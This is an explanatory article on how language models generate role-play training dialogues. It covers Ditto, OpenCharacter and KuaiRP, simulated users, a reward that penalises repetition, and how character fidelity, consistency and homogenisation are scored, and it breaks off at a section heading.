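# Role-play training dialogues written by language models: fidelity, consistency and homogenised characters

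## Characters, profiles and training dialogues

A role-play dialogue is a conversation in which at least one side speaks as a character, such as a figure from a novel, a historical person or an invented person. Developers train language models on thousands of these dialogues so that the models play characters better. People wrote most of the early dialogues, but language models increasingly write them, often producing both sides. The model that writes the dialogues is the generator and the model that learns from them is the student, though one model can be both.

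### The default assistant

In pre-training, developers train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of books, articles, code and forum posts. The resulting base model can only continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about Germany instead of answering. This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in the RLHF Book on how chat models learn to answer.

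Much of the text used in pre-training is about people or written by them, and predicting it well takes some grasp of what they know and want. Building on this, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training leaves a chat model able to simulate many characters, and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it makes role-play unsurprising, since a model would draw on the same stock of characters for a pirate's lines as for a helpful assistant's.

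The later training comes in two main kinds. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chat developers use both to favour replies that are helpful, accurate and polite. This produces the default assistant, the character a chat model plays when nobody has asked for another.

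Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant character inside three open models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 different roles, averaged its internal activity for each role, and found the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as bard and ghost at one end to reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the consultant end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading directions. When the team repeated the analysis with personality traits, calm and methodical fell on the assistant's side, and bitter and flippant fell on the opposite side. They conclude that training steers a model towards this region but only loosely holds it there.

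To play a bitter old man, a model has to depart from its trained behaviour, and its tendency to revert can spoil the portrayal. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-play research, gives the extreme case of a model playing the user's enemy, where being more helpful makes its performance worse.

### One training record

Take an invented character, Donald Rennie, a retired lighthouse keeper who distrusts doctors. A complete training record for him has three pieces.

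The profile is the written description that the model receives before the conversation starts. Rennie's might read: "You are Donald Rennie, 79. You kept the light at Skerry Head for thirty-one years, until the Board put in an automatic lamp. You live alone in the village below it. You have not seen a doctor since one told your wife Jean that her cough was nothing; she died the following spring. You speak in short sentences, seldom about feelings, and would sooner talk about the weather."

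Next, in the user's turn, a visitor says, "That hand looks bad. Shouldn't somebody see to it?" The record ends with Rennie's reply: "Somebody is. Me. I got it off a wet rope and salt water will sort it. The last doctor I listened to told Jean it was only a cough. Wind's going round to the north, so get yourself home before dark."

A chat model receives all this as one stretch of text, with markers that divide it into slots. The profile usually goes into the system slot, which holds standing instructions, and Rennie's words go into the slot labelled "assistant". Most records contain several exchanges, and many have fuller profiles. *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a project that trained Chinese-language models to play characters, lists what a profile should contain: identity, interests, viewpoints, experiences, achievements, social relationships, and a further category for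 skills and the like. It also includes behaviour, meaning catchphrases, dialect, favourite words and temperament.

The detail matters because a model will fill in whatever the profile leaves open. Given only the line "You are a retired lighthouse keeper", it would have to rely on its general idea of the trade, which doesn't include Jean or her cough. *From Persona to Personalization*, another survey (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes role-play of such broad types as relying on the statistical stereotypes in the model.

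Fine-tuning on the record works by prediction, as pre-training did, but developers usually count only the reply. If the reply consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) r₁ to rₙ, and p stands for everything before it, the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(r_j \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

where P is the probability that the student gives to each token in its turn. Suppose that before training the student gives "Somebody" one chance in a hundred as Rennie's opening word, since an assistant would more likely begin with sympathy. That word adds 4.6 to the sum. Once training has raised its chance to one half, it adds 0.7. In a longer conversation, as the RLHF Book explains, developers either count every reply by the character or only the last one, and in both cases they leave out the user's turns.

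The rest is usually left out of the loss because it can be much longer than the response. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of a record with 1,000 tokens of prompt and 50 of response. If every token counted, about 95% of the loss would come from the prompt, and the student would mostly be trained to reproduce text that the application supplies anyway. Role-play records can be similarly lopsided. In the dialogues that Zhou and colleagues released, the average profile is about eleven times as long as the average utterance.

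The convention may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five small models on three general instruction datasets, varying the loss weights on prompt and response between 0 and 1. The usual setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, did not have the best average benchmark score in any of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by about 6.5% on average, but some of that gain would be expected by chance, because the best of 35 settings is being compared with one fixed setting. Role-play also counted for little in those averages, since MT-Bench, one of the five benchmarks, has only a small group of role-play questions among its eighty. It remains open whether a student would play Rennie better if it also had to predict his profile.

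When training counts only the reply, the student learns any of the generator's habits that appear there, including stock phrases. The profile is still there as context, but it shapes the student only as far as the replies depend on it. A reply that would suit any stubborn old man is nearly as easy to predict without the lighthouse or Jean, so it gives the student little practice in using those details.

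### What the characters are for

The most familiar use is companionship, where people talk to a character for pleasure or comfort. *CharacterGLM* was made for this purpose, and so was *Echo-N1* (2025), whose developers drew character profiles from books, films and Wikipedia and had two models converse, one as the companion and one as the user. Characters are also used in games. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that play buyers and sellers in bargaining games or the inhabitants of a simulated society. It also distinguishes role-play, where the model takes on a persona, from personalisation, where the model adapts to the user's persona.

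Characters can also serve as practice partners. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of model-written counselling conversations, cites work on simulated patients for training counsellors. A character who gives in too easily makes a poor practice partner. For example, a student nurse would learn little from a Rennie who agreed to an appointment at the first suggestion.

The remaining use is less obviously role-play, because the character is the default assistant. Developers write or generate dialogues in which an assistant shows the manner they want, and train the model on them. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method and used it to give three models eleven personas, some humorous or caring and one malevolent. Users notice an assistant's manner. Lambert recalls in *An Introduction to Character Training*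 that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying users within about a day.

### Why models came to write the dialogues

People wrote the dialogues in early datasets. For Persona-Chat (2018), hired workers talked to each other in about 10,000 dialogues, each playing a persona described in a few sentences. Two collections from 2023 show the next stage, in which dataset builders soon began using language models.

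*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) collected its dialogues from volunteers. From December 2022, users of Character.AI, a commercial site for chatting with characters, ran a script that copied their conversations along with each character's description, greeting and sample chats. The public set has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, or about a million messages. The median conversation has 10 turns and the longest has 11,491. Users wrote their own messages and the site's model wrote the characters' replies, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the dataset "partially synthetic". Because the training loss is usually computed on the replies, a model trained on *PIPPA* in the ordinary way learns to imitate another model, with the human messages as context. Users still had some influence over the replies, because they could discard one and ask for another.

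Zhou and colleagues paid workers to write dialogues in pairs. One worker chose a character, filled in its profile and played it, while the other played either an acquaintance of the character or an ordinary user. The released data has 250 characters and 1,034 sessions, with about 16 rounds per session. For the unreleased data, they also used GPT-4, which wrote profiles for both speakers and then their dialogue. GPT-4's Chinese read like formal written prose, so workers had to reword it as speech.

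In the *Oscars* survey, Chen and colleagues write that dialogues from hired role-players are high in quality but expensive and lacking in diversity. Novels and scripts supply well-written characters, but these characters don't talk the way users talk to a chatbot. Some fields have hardly any human material. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* reports that researchers have turned to generated counselling sessions because real ones are scarce and confidential.

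Generated text, by contrast, is cheap. Gosling and Dale cite Alpaca, an early chat model whose makers spent less than $600 in total on model-written examples and training. Lambert says in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that models before GPT-4's class were too unreliable to write or check training data, but that within a year or two models were far better than people at producing answers. Role-play datasets grew accordingly. The dataset in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) has 3,902 characters, and the one in *OpenCharacter* (2025) has about 20,000 characters and over 100,000 sessions. By 2026, nearly all frontier models train on some kind of model-written data, according to *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026).

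Lambert's comparison is of answers, though, and a good answer is different from a good line of dialogue. The same study of child-adult talk compared one set of generated dialogues with several kinds of real conversation. The vocabulary matched, but the generated sentences were much too tidy, without the fragments and false starts of speech. *Echo-N1* evidently found a similar gap, since it added conversations by human writers to supply nuance that the generated ones lacked. Its editors then reworded robotic phrasing in the generated dialogues and removed typing errors and verbal tics from the human ones. This editing may improve a companion, but for Rennie a verbal tic could be a large part of the character.

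### How a dataset can pass one test and fail another

How well a generator has written its characters depends on their fidelity, consistency and distinctness, which a count of characters does not measure. Fidelity is how well a reply fits the character's knowledge, speech, personality and values. Consistency is whether the character stays the same from turn to turn and from one conversation to the next. When different characters do not stay distinct, the dataset suffers from homogenisation, or persona collapse where it affects a whole population of characters that one model plays.

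Dialogues can be faithful to a character's profile and still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a generator writes two hundred dialogues for Rennie, and every reply fits his profile as a terse widower who doesn't want a doctor. The profile mentions no family except Jean. In one dialogue he has a brother in Aberdeen, and in another he grew up an only child. A judge who checks each reply against the profile will miss the contradiction, which appears only when someone compares the two dialogues.

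Now suppose that whenever doctors come up, Rennie answers, "I appreciate your concern, but I do have some reservations about the medical profession." He is consistent, because his history, opinions and tone never change, but he sounds like the default assistant complaining about doctors.

Characters can pass checks for both fidelity and consistency and still be homogenised. For example, Rennie might have two neighbours: Moira Tait, a seamstress who will not use a bank, and a ferry cook who has fallen out with the church. The generator makes all three terse and gives each a dead spouse and a parting remark about the weather. Nothing in either neighbour's profile rules this out, and all three characters stay the same from one conversation to the next. Each passes when checked alone, even though little besides their grudges distinguishes them.

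Two keepers from the same lighthouse service should have a good deal in common, so the differences to look for are those their profiles call for. Difference alone is not enough. If Tait had been talkative and Rennie terse, swapping their replies throughout the dataset would have left them just as different from each other, but neither would have matched the profile.

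## How language models write the dialogues

A language model asked only for "a conversation with a lighthouse keeper" has to make up the keeper, his visitor and everything they say. Developers usually supply part of this themselves, such as a character from an encyclopedia, questions from an existing dataset or a user's mood from a list, and the model fills in the rest according to its own tendencies. Three methods that appeared between January 2024 and September 2026 (Ditto, OpenCharacter and KuaiRP) differ considerably in which parts they leave to the model.

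### Ditto: written with the profile, learnt without it

GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated many early role-play datasets, and weaker models learnt to copy them. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* introduces Ditto, a method designed to work without a stronger teacher. Lu and colleagues assume that pre-training has already taught a chat model how many well-known people lived and talked. If so, the model can write its own role-play data and then learn from it.

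The characters come from Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia. The team ranks real and fictional people by the number of Wikimedia pages about them and keeps the top of the list, so the 3,902 characters are mostly famous. Each profile consists of a short description, a list of facts and the character's Wikipedia article.

The generator then writes the questions. It receives two profiles at a time and must produce three questions that one character can answer but the other cannot, because of era, age, occupation or a similar difference. If Rennie were paired with Edward III of England, one question might be how to change an electric lamp. This would test Rennie's knowledge, while the king should give a puzzled refusal in character.

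The prompt for each reply contains the profile, the question, and instructions to stay in role, to refuse unsuitable questions in character and explain why, and not to keep repeating the character's name. Lu and colleagues compare this to reading comprehension, since the prompt contains the answer. In their published algorithm, however, the prompt leaves out the earlier exchanges, so a conversation of about five turns is a series of separate answers. It gives a student little practice in referring back to something the character said two turns before.

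Before fine-tuning, the team deletes the profile from every record and leaves a one-line introduction, such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England." The replies are unchanged, so they still contain facts from the profile. The student has to draw those facts from pre-training instead of copying them from the profile. Lu and colleagues want to strengthen this ability because they define role-play as starting from a name or a short description.

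Removing details from the profile makes sense only if the character appeared in the student's pre-training data. For an invented character, it would train the student to make things up. Suppose Rennie's profile were cut to "You are Donald Rennie, a retired lighthouse keeper", while his reply still mentioned his dead wife, Jean, and her cough. Jean would not be in the pre-training data, so the student could lower its loss only by learning to invent such details without being prompted.

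The team tested the students on 100 characters who were not in the training set. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions and judged the results. For the identity score, it picks the speaker of a conversation from four names, so guessing would give 0.25. The knowledge score, from 1 to 10, measures agreement with the relevant facts, and the rejection score is the share of questions that the character correctly answers or refuses. The largest student, with 72 billion parameters, rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on identity, from 4.92 to 6.64 on knowledge and from 0.67 to 0.82 on rejection. GPT-4 scored 0.80, 7.62 and 0.85.

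Lu and colleagues call the identity score "consistency", but it is closer to a test of fidelity, because a character who contradicted himself could still get full marks if the judge recognised him. Recognising the king is easy when he mentions his kingdom. The method's gain also looks larger because the team started with versions of Alibaba's Qwen chat models from which they had left out the usual role-play training. An ordinary chat model would probably have started above 0.54.

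A better prompt improved the smallest student model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did. Given only a one-line introduction, the untrained model scored 0.60 on identity and 3.13 on knowledge. With the longer instructions for writing replies, but still no profile, it scored 0.76 and 3.77. Fine-tuning brought it to 0.78 and 3.81. The team made this comparison only for the smallest model, so a better prompt may also have produced some of the larger models' gains.

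### What a weaker generator can teach

Using different models as generator and student can show which one limits performance. Lu and colleagues had four sizes of Qwen, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, each write a set of dialogues, then trained all four sizes on each set. They also scored each generator's replies to the test questions when it was given the profile.

Every student model did better than its teacher on identity, even when the teacher was far smaller. The students did worse than their teachers on knowledge and rejection. The paper concludes that a student can learn the manner of role-play from poor examples, but its own knowledge limits what it can say about a character.

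In every record, whoever the character is, the reply is in the first person, stays in role and declines anachronistic questions. Thousands of imperfect examples are enough to teach this manner, but the facts differ for each character. The test characters were new, so the training dialogues could not have taught the student about them, while the teachers were given the profiles when they were scored. The experiment was therefore almost bound to find that students score lower on knowledge than their teachers. A more informative result is that a better teacher hardly helped, as the 1.8-billion-parameter student's knowledge score rose only slightly when its generator grew from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

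The generator matters more for large students than this conclusion suggests. After training on dialogues written by the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the 72-billion model scored about the same on knowledge as the 7-billion model trained on its own dialogues (4.97). This was close to the 72-billion model's score before training, 4.92, whereas training on its own dialogues raised its score to 6.64. Poor questions may be part of the reason. Annotators checked 400 of the generated questions and found that the larger models much more often wrote questions that suited one character and not the other.

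### OpenCharacter: twenty thousand people who do not exist

Encyclopedias contain a limited number of characters, and these are unlike most of the people that users invent. *OpenCharacter*, from Tencent, aims to produce a student model that can play anyone from a description, so it uses invented characters for training and keeps their profiles in the training records.

Their characters come from Persona Hub, a collection of one- or two-sentence descriptions of people. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built it by giving a language model passages of web text and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For example, the model inferred a paediatric nurse from a hospital's guideline on injections for children. This method misses people who leave little trace on the web, so they next asked the model who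 was close to each persona. For the nurse, it named a chronically ill child, a colleague and a drug company's representative. They repeated this step up to six times.

Many of the generated personas were nearly the same, so Ge and colleagues removed those that were more than 0.9 similar to another, comparing first the words they shared and then a numerical measure of meaning. This left 1,015,863,523 personas. They released 200,000 of these at first and added 370 million expert personas in February 2025. The filter is loose, and they suggest a cut-off of 0.5 for anyone who needs fewer but more varied personas. It also compares only the descriptions, not how the personas would talk.

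A one-sentence persona gives a model little to play a character from. *DeepPersona* (2025), a later project that generates much more detailed personas, makes the same criticism of synthetic personas in general. *OpenCharacter* has GPT-4o expand each one-sentence persona into a profile with a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, experience and personality. Given "a seamstress who will not use a bank", GPT-4o has to invent her past. If it tends to make solitary characters widows, those characters will resemble each other before any dialogue is written.

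The user's side of each dialogue is an existing question, so no model plays the user. The team took 102,084 questions from LIMA and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets, and from a set released with Persona Hub. It gave each question to three characters, which produced about 306,000 question-and-answer pairs, or about fifteen per character. But the questions were written for an assistant, so Rennie might have to plan a week of vegetarian dinners or explain a sorting algorithm, and he could do either in short, gruff sentences without mentioning Jean or the lamp.

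The team tried two ways of getting the replies. In one, the generator receives the dataset's existing answer and rewrites it as the character would say it. In the other, it receives only the question and writes a new answer. Rewriting keeps the facts of the original, which could be useful in a game or novel whose world has its own rules. But with the same questions and the same generator, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, training on rewritten answers lowered the student's score from 4.62 to 4.37 out of 5, while training on new ones raised it to 4.66. The developers attribute the drop to the original answers, which come from early datasets and are weaker.

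These scores are from a shortened form of PersonaGym, a benchmark in which a model plays 200 personas and GPT-4o marks the replies from 1 to 5 on five scales. The full version has 10,000 questions. There the final student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already been trained as a chat model, went from 4.45 to 4.52. The separate scales tell more than the average does:

| PersonaGym scale | Student before training | Student after training | 70B model that wrote the replies |
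|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic habits | 4.05 | 4.27 | 4.33 |
| Toxicity control | 4.58 | 4.78 | 4.59 |
| Persona consistency | 4.54 | 4.51 | 4.72 |
| Expected action | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.59 |
| Action justification | 4.57 | 4.58 | 4.64 |
| Average | 4.45 | 4.52 | 4.58 |

All of the gain comes from toxicity control and linguistic habits, meaning how well the speech suits the persona. The student's speech now suits the persona almost as well as the generator's, but the student fits the persona's attributes no better than before, and the generator still scores much higher there. The Ditto experiment had a similar result, though this one used a different model family and invented characters, and left the profiles in the records.

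The developers also compared generators, and the student's score for linguistic habits moved towards that of the model whose replies it was trained on. On the shortened test, the student scored 4.05 before this training. Training on replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which itself scored 4.38, raised the score to 4.31. Training on GPT-4o's replies to the same questions lowered it to 3.89; GPT-4o itself scored 3.69. A generator that is poor at imitating how different people talk can therefore make a student worse at it.

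Some of the rise in toxicity control may come from a line in the system prompt and not from the training. In *OpenCharacter*'s training records, the system prompt for every character includes the instruction "Be helpful and harmless to the user's requests." The trained student was also tested with this line in its prompt, while the untrained models were tested with PersonaGym's own prompt. The line is also a strange instruction to give 20,000 characters, because it requires all of them to adopt the manner of the default assistant.

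### KuaiRP: a second model as the user

A character in a game has to deal with players who joke, sulk and change the subject, and questions from an instruction dataset give little practice in that. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the games laboratory of the Chinese company Kuaishou has one model play the character and another play the user.

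The dialogues use only 25 characters: 12 from a novel and 13 invented for the same fictional world. Each profile has fixed headings for background, speech, personality, the limits of the character's knowledge, and behaviour that a particular event should trigger. It also describes the player, so that the character can be casual with a friend and formal with a stranger. Because this description includes the player's gender, each character has two versions, which makes 50 prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, plays the characters. Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, plays the users in ten styles, with the emojis, broken sentences and bad punctuation of online chat.

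A style alone was not enough to make the simulated users behave like people, so the program also inserts a temporary instruction from a list of behaviours just before a user's turn. The instruction may tell the user model to be uncooperative, start a new topic, leave words out, or try to talk the character out of its role. The authors found that an instruction here worked better than changing the user's original prompt, because it is closer to the words the model is about to write.

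Some of the instructions make the user ask about the character's past, the fictional world or something said earlier in the conversation. These instructions matter most for what a student can learn. For example, if a visitor asks Rennie why he never remarried, the reply has to draw on his profile.

Even so, most conversations leave part of the profile unused. If the profile says that Rennie plays the accordion and he never mentions it, Wang and colleagues treat that detail as noise, because training on the record would teach the student model to ignore details in a profile. After each conversation, a program compares each item in the profile with the character's replies and deletes any item that no reply reflects. They call this reverse profile filtering. As a side effect, records of the same character contain different parts of his profile, which adds some variety.

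The evidence for the filter is thin. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 90.92 out of 100 for adherence to the character's settings with the filter and 89.20 without it. Scores varied by about two points over five runs, so the difference may be chance. A student half that size gained 0.3 points. Both students did worse with the filter at remembering facts from earlier in the conversation, though those scores vary even more. Deleting traits that don't show in the conversation is also risky, because some traits consist in not doing something. Rennie speaks "seldom about feelings", so a conversation in which he never mentions them fits that trait, but a program looking for related replies could easily find none and delete the trait.

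The researchers also had to vary the length of the conversations. At first they generated 20 conversations of 15 turns for every pairing of character and user, and the student deteriorated after about ten turns. They replaced these with four conversations each of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns. The total is still 300 turns per pairing, but the student now trains on examples of how a character sounds late in a long conversation. They report that this largely fixed the problem.

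### Whether the simulated users are any good

A student doesn't usually learn from the user's turns, but those turns determine what the character practises. For example, if Rennie's visitors always drop the subject when he tells them to, he never practises refusing a second time.

Early results looked fairly promising. In *LLM Roleplay* (2024), Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych gave models a description of a person and a goal, and had them question a chatbot. Volunteers then saw each conversation beside one in which a real person had pursued the same goal. They failed to pick out the simulated one in 33.75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The weaker models had trouble keeping to the user's side of the conversation. Vicuna, for example, often wrote the chatbot's answer as well as its own question.

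Later work is more critical, nearly always because the simulated user is a chat model and writes like one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns, compared with 19.9% of real users'. In a test in *TRACER* (2026) of telling simulated customers from real ones, the lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences counted against prompted commercial models in 94% to 99% of cases. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) says simulated users create an "easy mode" for the model they talk to, since they are polite, wordy and quick to supply every detail.

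*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants were worse at playing users. The researchers instead trained a model on the users' half of real ChatGPT conversations. On their measure of variety in opening messages, real users scored 94%, the new model about the same, and GPT-4o playing a user 74%. The new model was also harder to help. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user, an assistant's success rate on coding and mathematics problems dropped from 74.6% to 57.4%.

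In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user affects the assistant being trained. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. When 283 people compared the results, they preferred the copy trained with a chat model playing the user to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. With a user model fine-tuned on real people's messages, the figure was 58%. In a second comparison, on tasks from real conversations, the advantage of the fine-tuned user was especially large for role-play, at 11.8 percentage points.

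Their chat-model user was Qwen2.5-14B, the model that plays the users in KuaiRP. They also tried adding descriptions such as "Be Impatient" to the user's prompt, which is close to KuaiRP's user styles. On the tasks from real conversations, the assistant trained with these users beat the untrained assistant 61% of the time, compared with 55% for training with the plain chat-model user and 68% with the fine-tuned user. If the same holds for characters, KuaiRP's instructions to its users probably help but don't make up for the lack of real players. The comparison is indirect, because KuaiRP's student first learns by imitating Claude's replies, whereas this assistant learnt only from scores on its own replies.

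Models asked to behave badly can also overdo it. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had models continue transcripts of real meetings and debates. A judge model rated how collaborative the speakers were, from 1 to 10. The real continuations averaged 5.7, while those GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time averaged 8.6. When GPT-4.1 was told to include evasions, interruptions and misunderstandings about as often as the real speakers had, its average fell to 1.3. When it wrote all thirty turns at once, the same instruction had almost no effect, and the average was 9.4.

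KuaiRP avoids part of this problem. Its program picks the behaviour and when it occurs, so the user model never has to judge how often people are rude. The models also take turns, which these results suggest allows more friction than having one model write the whole conversation. However, the results come from meetings and may not apply to chats with a game character, and a user model that has to be uncooperative for one turn may still exaggerate the behaviour.

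### A reward that rejects repetition

After fine-tuning, KuaiRP's student model wrote longer replies as a conversation went on, sometimes broke the rules for marking actions, and copied its own earlier sentences. Wang and colleagues corrected these faults by reinforcement learning, with a reward that needs no judge model. A reply scores 1 if it follows the format, has no more than 100 characters of speech, and does not repeat what the character has already said. Otherwise it scores 0.

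For the repetition test, the program splits the new reply and the character's earlier replies into sentences, and ignores those with fewer than five characters. It removes the spaces and lists every pair of neighbouring letters, or bigram, in each sentence. If G(a) is the set of bigrams in a new sentence and G(b) the set in an old one, their overlap is

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|G(a) \cap G(b)|}{|G(a) \cup G(b)|}$$

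that is, the number of bigrams they share divided by the number that occur in either. If any pair of sentences has an overlap above 0.4, the reply fails.

Suppose Rennie has already said "The wind is up", which contains ten bigrams: th, he, ew, wi, in, nd, di, is, su and up. Now he says "The wind is north", which contains twelve different bigrams, eight of them shared with the first sentence. The two sentences have 14 different bigrams in total, so the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57, and the reply scores 0. If he had said "A gale is coming", only "in" and "is" would match, so the overlap would be 2/20, or 0.10, and the reply would pass.

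The test therefore detects repeated wording but not repeated ideas. Rennie could end every reply with a remark about the weather and still pass, as long as he phrased it differently each time. The test would also penalise him for repeating a catchphrase, even one from his profile. And because it compares replies only within a single conversation, it can't detect that Moira Tait ended her conversation with the same sentence as Rennie.

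The team's variety score rose from 88 to 98 out of 100 after this training, but the reward used almost the same test, so a rise was to be expected. The share of replies of suitable length rose from 77% to 100%. Adherence to the character's settings stayed at about 91, so the student models did not get better at playing the character.

Training on one fictional world also made the student worse at using software tools, which characters in the game need to do. Its score on a general test of tool use halved, from 24.8 to 12.5. To repair this, Wang and colleagues trained the original model again, this time with the role-play model as its teacher. The original model wrote replies, and training made each word more or less probable according to how likely the teacher was to write it. This restored the tool use and passed on the characters' manner almost completely, but the new student answered only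 10% of questions about the fictional world correctly, against 34% for its teacher. The teacher could only rate what the student wrote, and the student almost never wrote the names and events of a world it hadn't been trained on. A second round, which used only dialogues about that world and showed the student the teacher's most likely words, raised the figure to 33%.

Dialogues like these also go out of date as base models improve. When the team repeated the process with a newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B, they found no stable improvement, because the model already stayed in character very well. They attribute the lack of improvement to the training dialogues, whose quality had fallen behind that of the models they were meant to train. They also acknowledge that they never measured whether the characters were fun to talk to, which players may care about more than accuracy.

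### What the developers decide and what they leave open

Ditto's developers decide who the characters are and what is true of them. The generator writes both the questions and the replies, so it determines how a medieval king or a girl in Wonderland sounds. In *OpenCharacter*, the developers supply the questions and a sentence or two about each person. One model writes the life story and another supplies the voice, and neither has any record of what it wrote for the previous character. KuaiRP's developers specify much more, including the characters, the users' moods, the length of the conversations and how much a character may repeat himself. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes every line the characters speak in the training dialogues, so any habit that persists across profiles will appear in all 25 characters.

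More checking helps with some of this. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' *CharDuplex* (2026), a project on spoken characters, one model writes each dialogue and a second compares it with the character's description and looks for contradictions between turns. Small faults are then corrected and bad dialogues rewritten. But the project has 40,608 dialogues for 70 characters, about 580 each, and the second model checks them one at a time, so it can't detect contradictions between dialogues.

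None of these checks would show that different characters talk alike. Persona Hub's filter compares descriptions, KuaiRP's reward compares sentences within a conversation, and *CharDuplex*'s checker compares a dialogue with its own profile.

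## Fidelity: whether a reply fits the character

Fidelity, or how well a reply fits the character, has five parts: what the character knows, what they cannot know, how they speak, their personality and their values. Donald Rennie, the retired lighthouse keeper, should know how the old lamp at Skerry Head worked and who Jean was, but not how to set up a smartphone or what the doctor privately thought of Jean's cough. He speaks in short sentences. Stubbornness is part of his personality, and his values lead him to prefer a bad hand to a doctor's help.

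A profile can hardly list everything a character doesn't know. For *PsyMem*, Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 5,414 characters from novels and used examples to address this problem. They turned each novel into a searchable store of memories, and when a character had no memory relevant to a question, GPT-4o wrote a refusal in that character's name. This produced 800 refusals for 100 characters. In one example, Quasimodo from *The Hunchback of Notre-Dame* doesn't know about a torch, presumably the electric kind. The method is rough because novels leave out most of what people know. Quasimodo could surely peel an onion, for instance, though perhaps no scene shows him doing it.

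Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, reserve "persona fidelity" for behaviour and treat the recall of facts separately. They have good reason to, because a reply can get every fact right and still not sound like the character. "Sadly, my wife Jean passed away the spring after her cough was dismissed" is accurate, but it doesn't sound like Rennie. For training dialogues, the narrow sense leaves out too much, because a reply in which Rennie had forgotten Jean would be wrong even if it captured his gruff manner.

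### The keeper asked to write computer code

Suppose a user asks Rennie for a Python function that sorts a list. The default assistant would supply a few correct lines of code. The same code from Rennie would be helpful but unfaithful, because he cannot know how to write it. Grumbling while he supplied it would suit his speech but would not make the reply faithful. A faithful reply, such as "Only python I ever heard of was in a zoo. Try the schoolmaster's lad," would not help a user who needed the function.

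Staying within the character's knowledge isn't enough to make a reply faithful either. "I'm afraid programming is outside my experience, but I'd be happy to help with something else!" does this for Rennie and reads smoothly, but the speaker is plainly the default assistant. Fluency depends on the sentences, helpfulness on what the user wants, and fidelity on the profile, so a reply can be faithful even when it is neither fluent nor helpful.

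Fidelity is harder to judge when the profile leaves out relevant details. According to Rennie's profile, the Board put in an automatic lamp. He may have spent his last weeks at the light watching an engineer program its controller, and he may remember some of the programming with contempt. The profile doesn't mention this, but it is consistent with it. Many different replies can therefore be faithful, so a scorer has to look for conflicts with the profile rather than a match with one right answer. A developer who puts Rennie in a homework app may want the code anyway, but that product decision doesn't make the code something Rennie would write.

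### Ways of scoring it

Older automatic measures count how many words a reply shares with a reference text, such as the line in the novel. They suit role-play badly for the reason just given. People can judge a reply directly, but this is slow and expensive, and two groups may reach different verdicts. Most researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, and give it one of several tasks.

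One is identification, or picking the speaker from a list of candidates, as in Ditto's identity score. This replaces a judgement of taste with a question that has a known answer, but the difficulty depends entirely on the other candidates. Rennie is easy to tell from Edward III, so a list that included another retired keeper on the same coast would better test whether Rennie's replies are distinctive.

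A fact check compares a reply with each claim in the character's profile. It would catch Rennie giving the wrong year for Jean's death, but it would also pass replies in which Rennie says nothing about himself, because they don't contradict the profile.

Other researchers give the character a personality questionnaire, often one based on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and compare the answers with the intended personality. Li and colleagues object that a questionnaire is a static interview. A model playing Rennie could strongly disagree that he trusts people easily, then warmly thank the doctor for her advice in the next scene. Cheng and colleagues also criticise the Myers-Briggs test because it sorts people into one of two types on each trait and so cannot record how introverted somebody is.

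The most common method is for a judge to read the profile and the reply and give a single holistic score, usually from 1 to 5, as in the PersonaGym benchmark that OpenCharacter used. With a good judge, this method works for any character, and it costs little to run.

### Whether a judge can tell who is speaking

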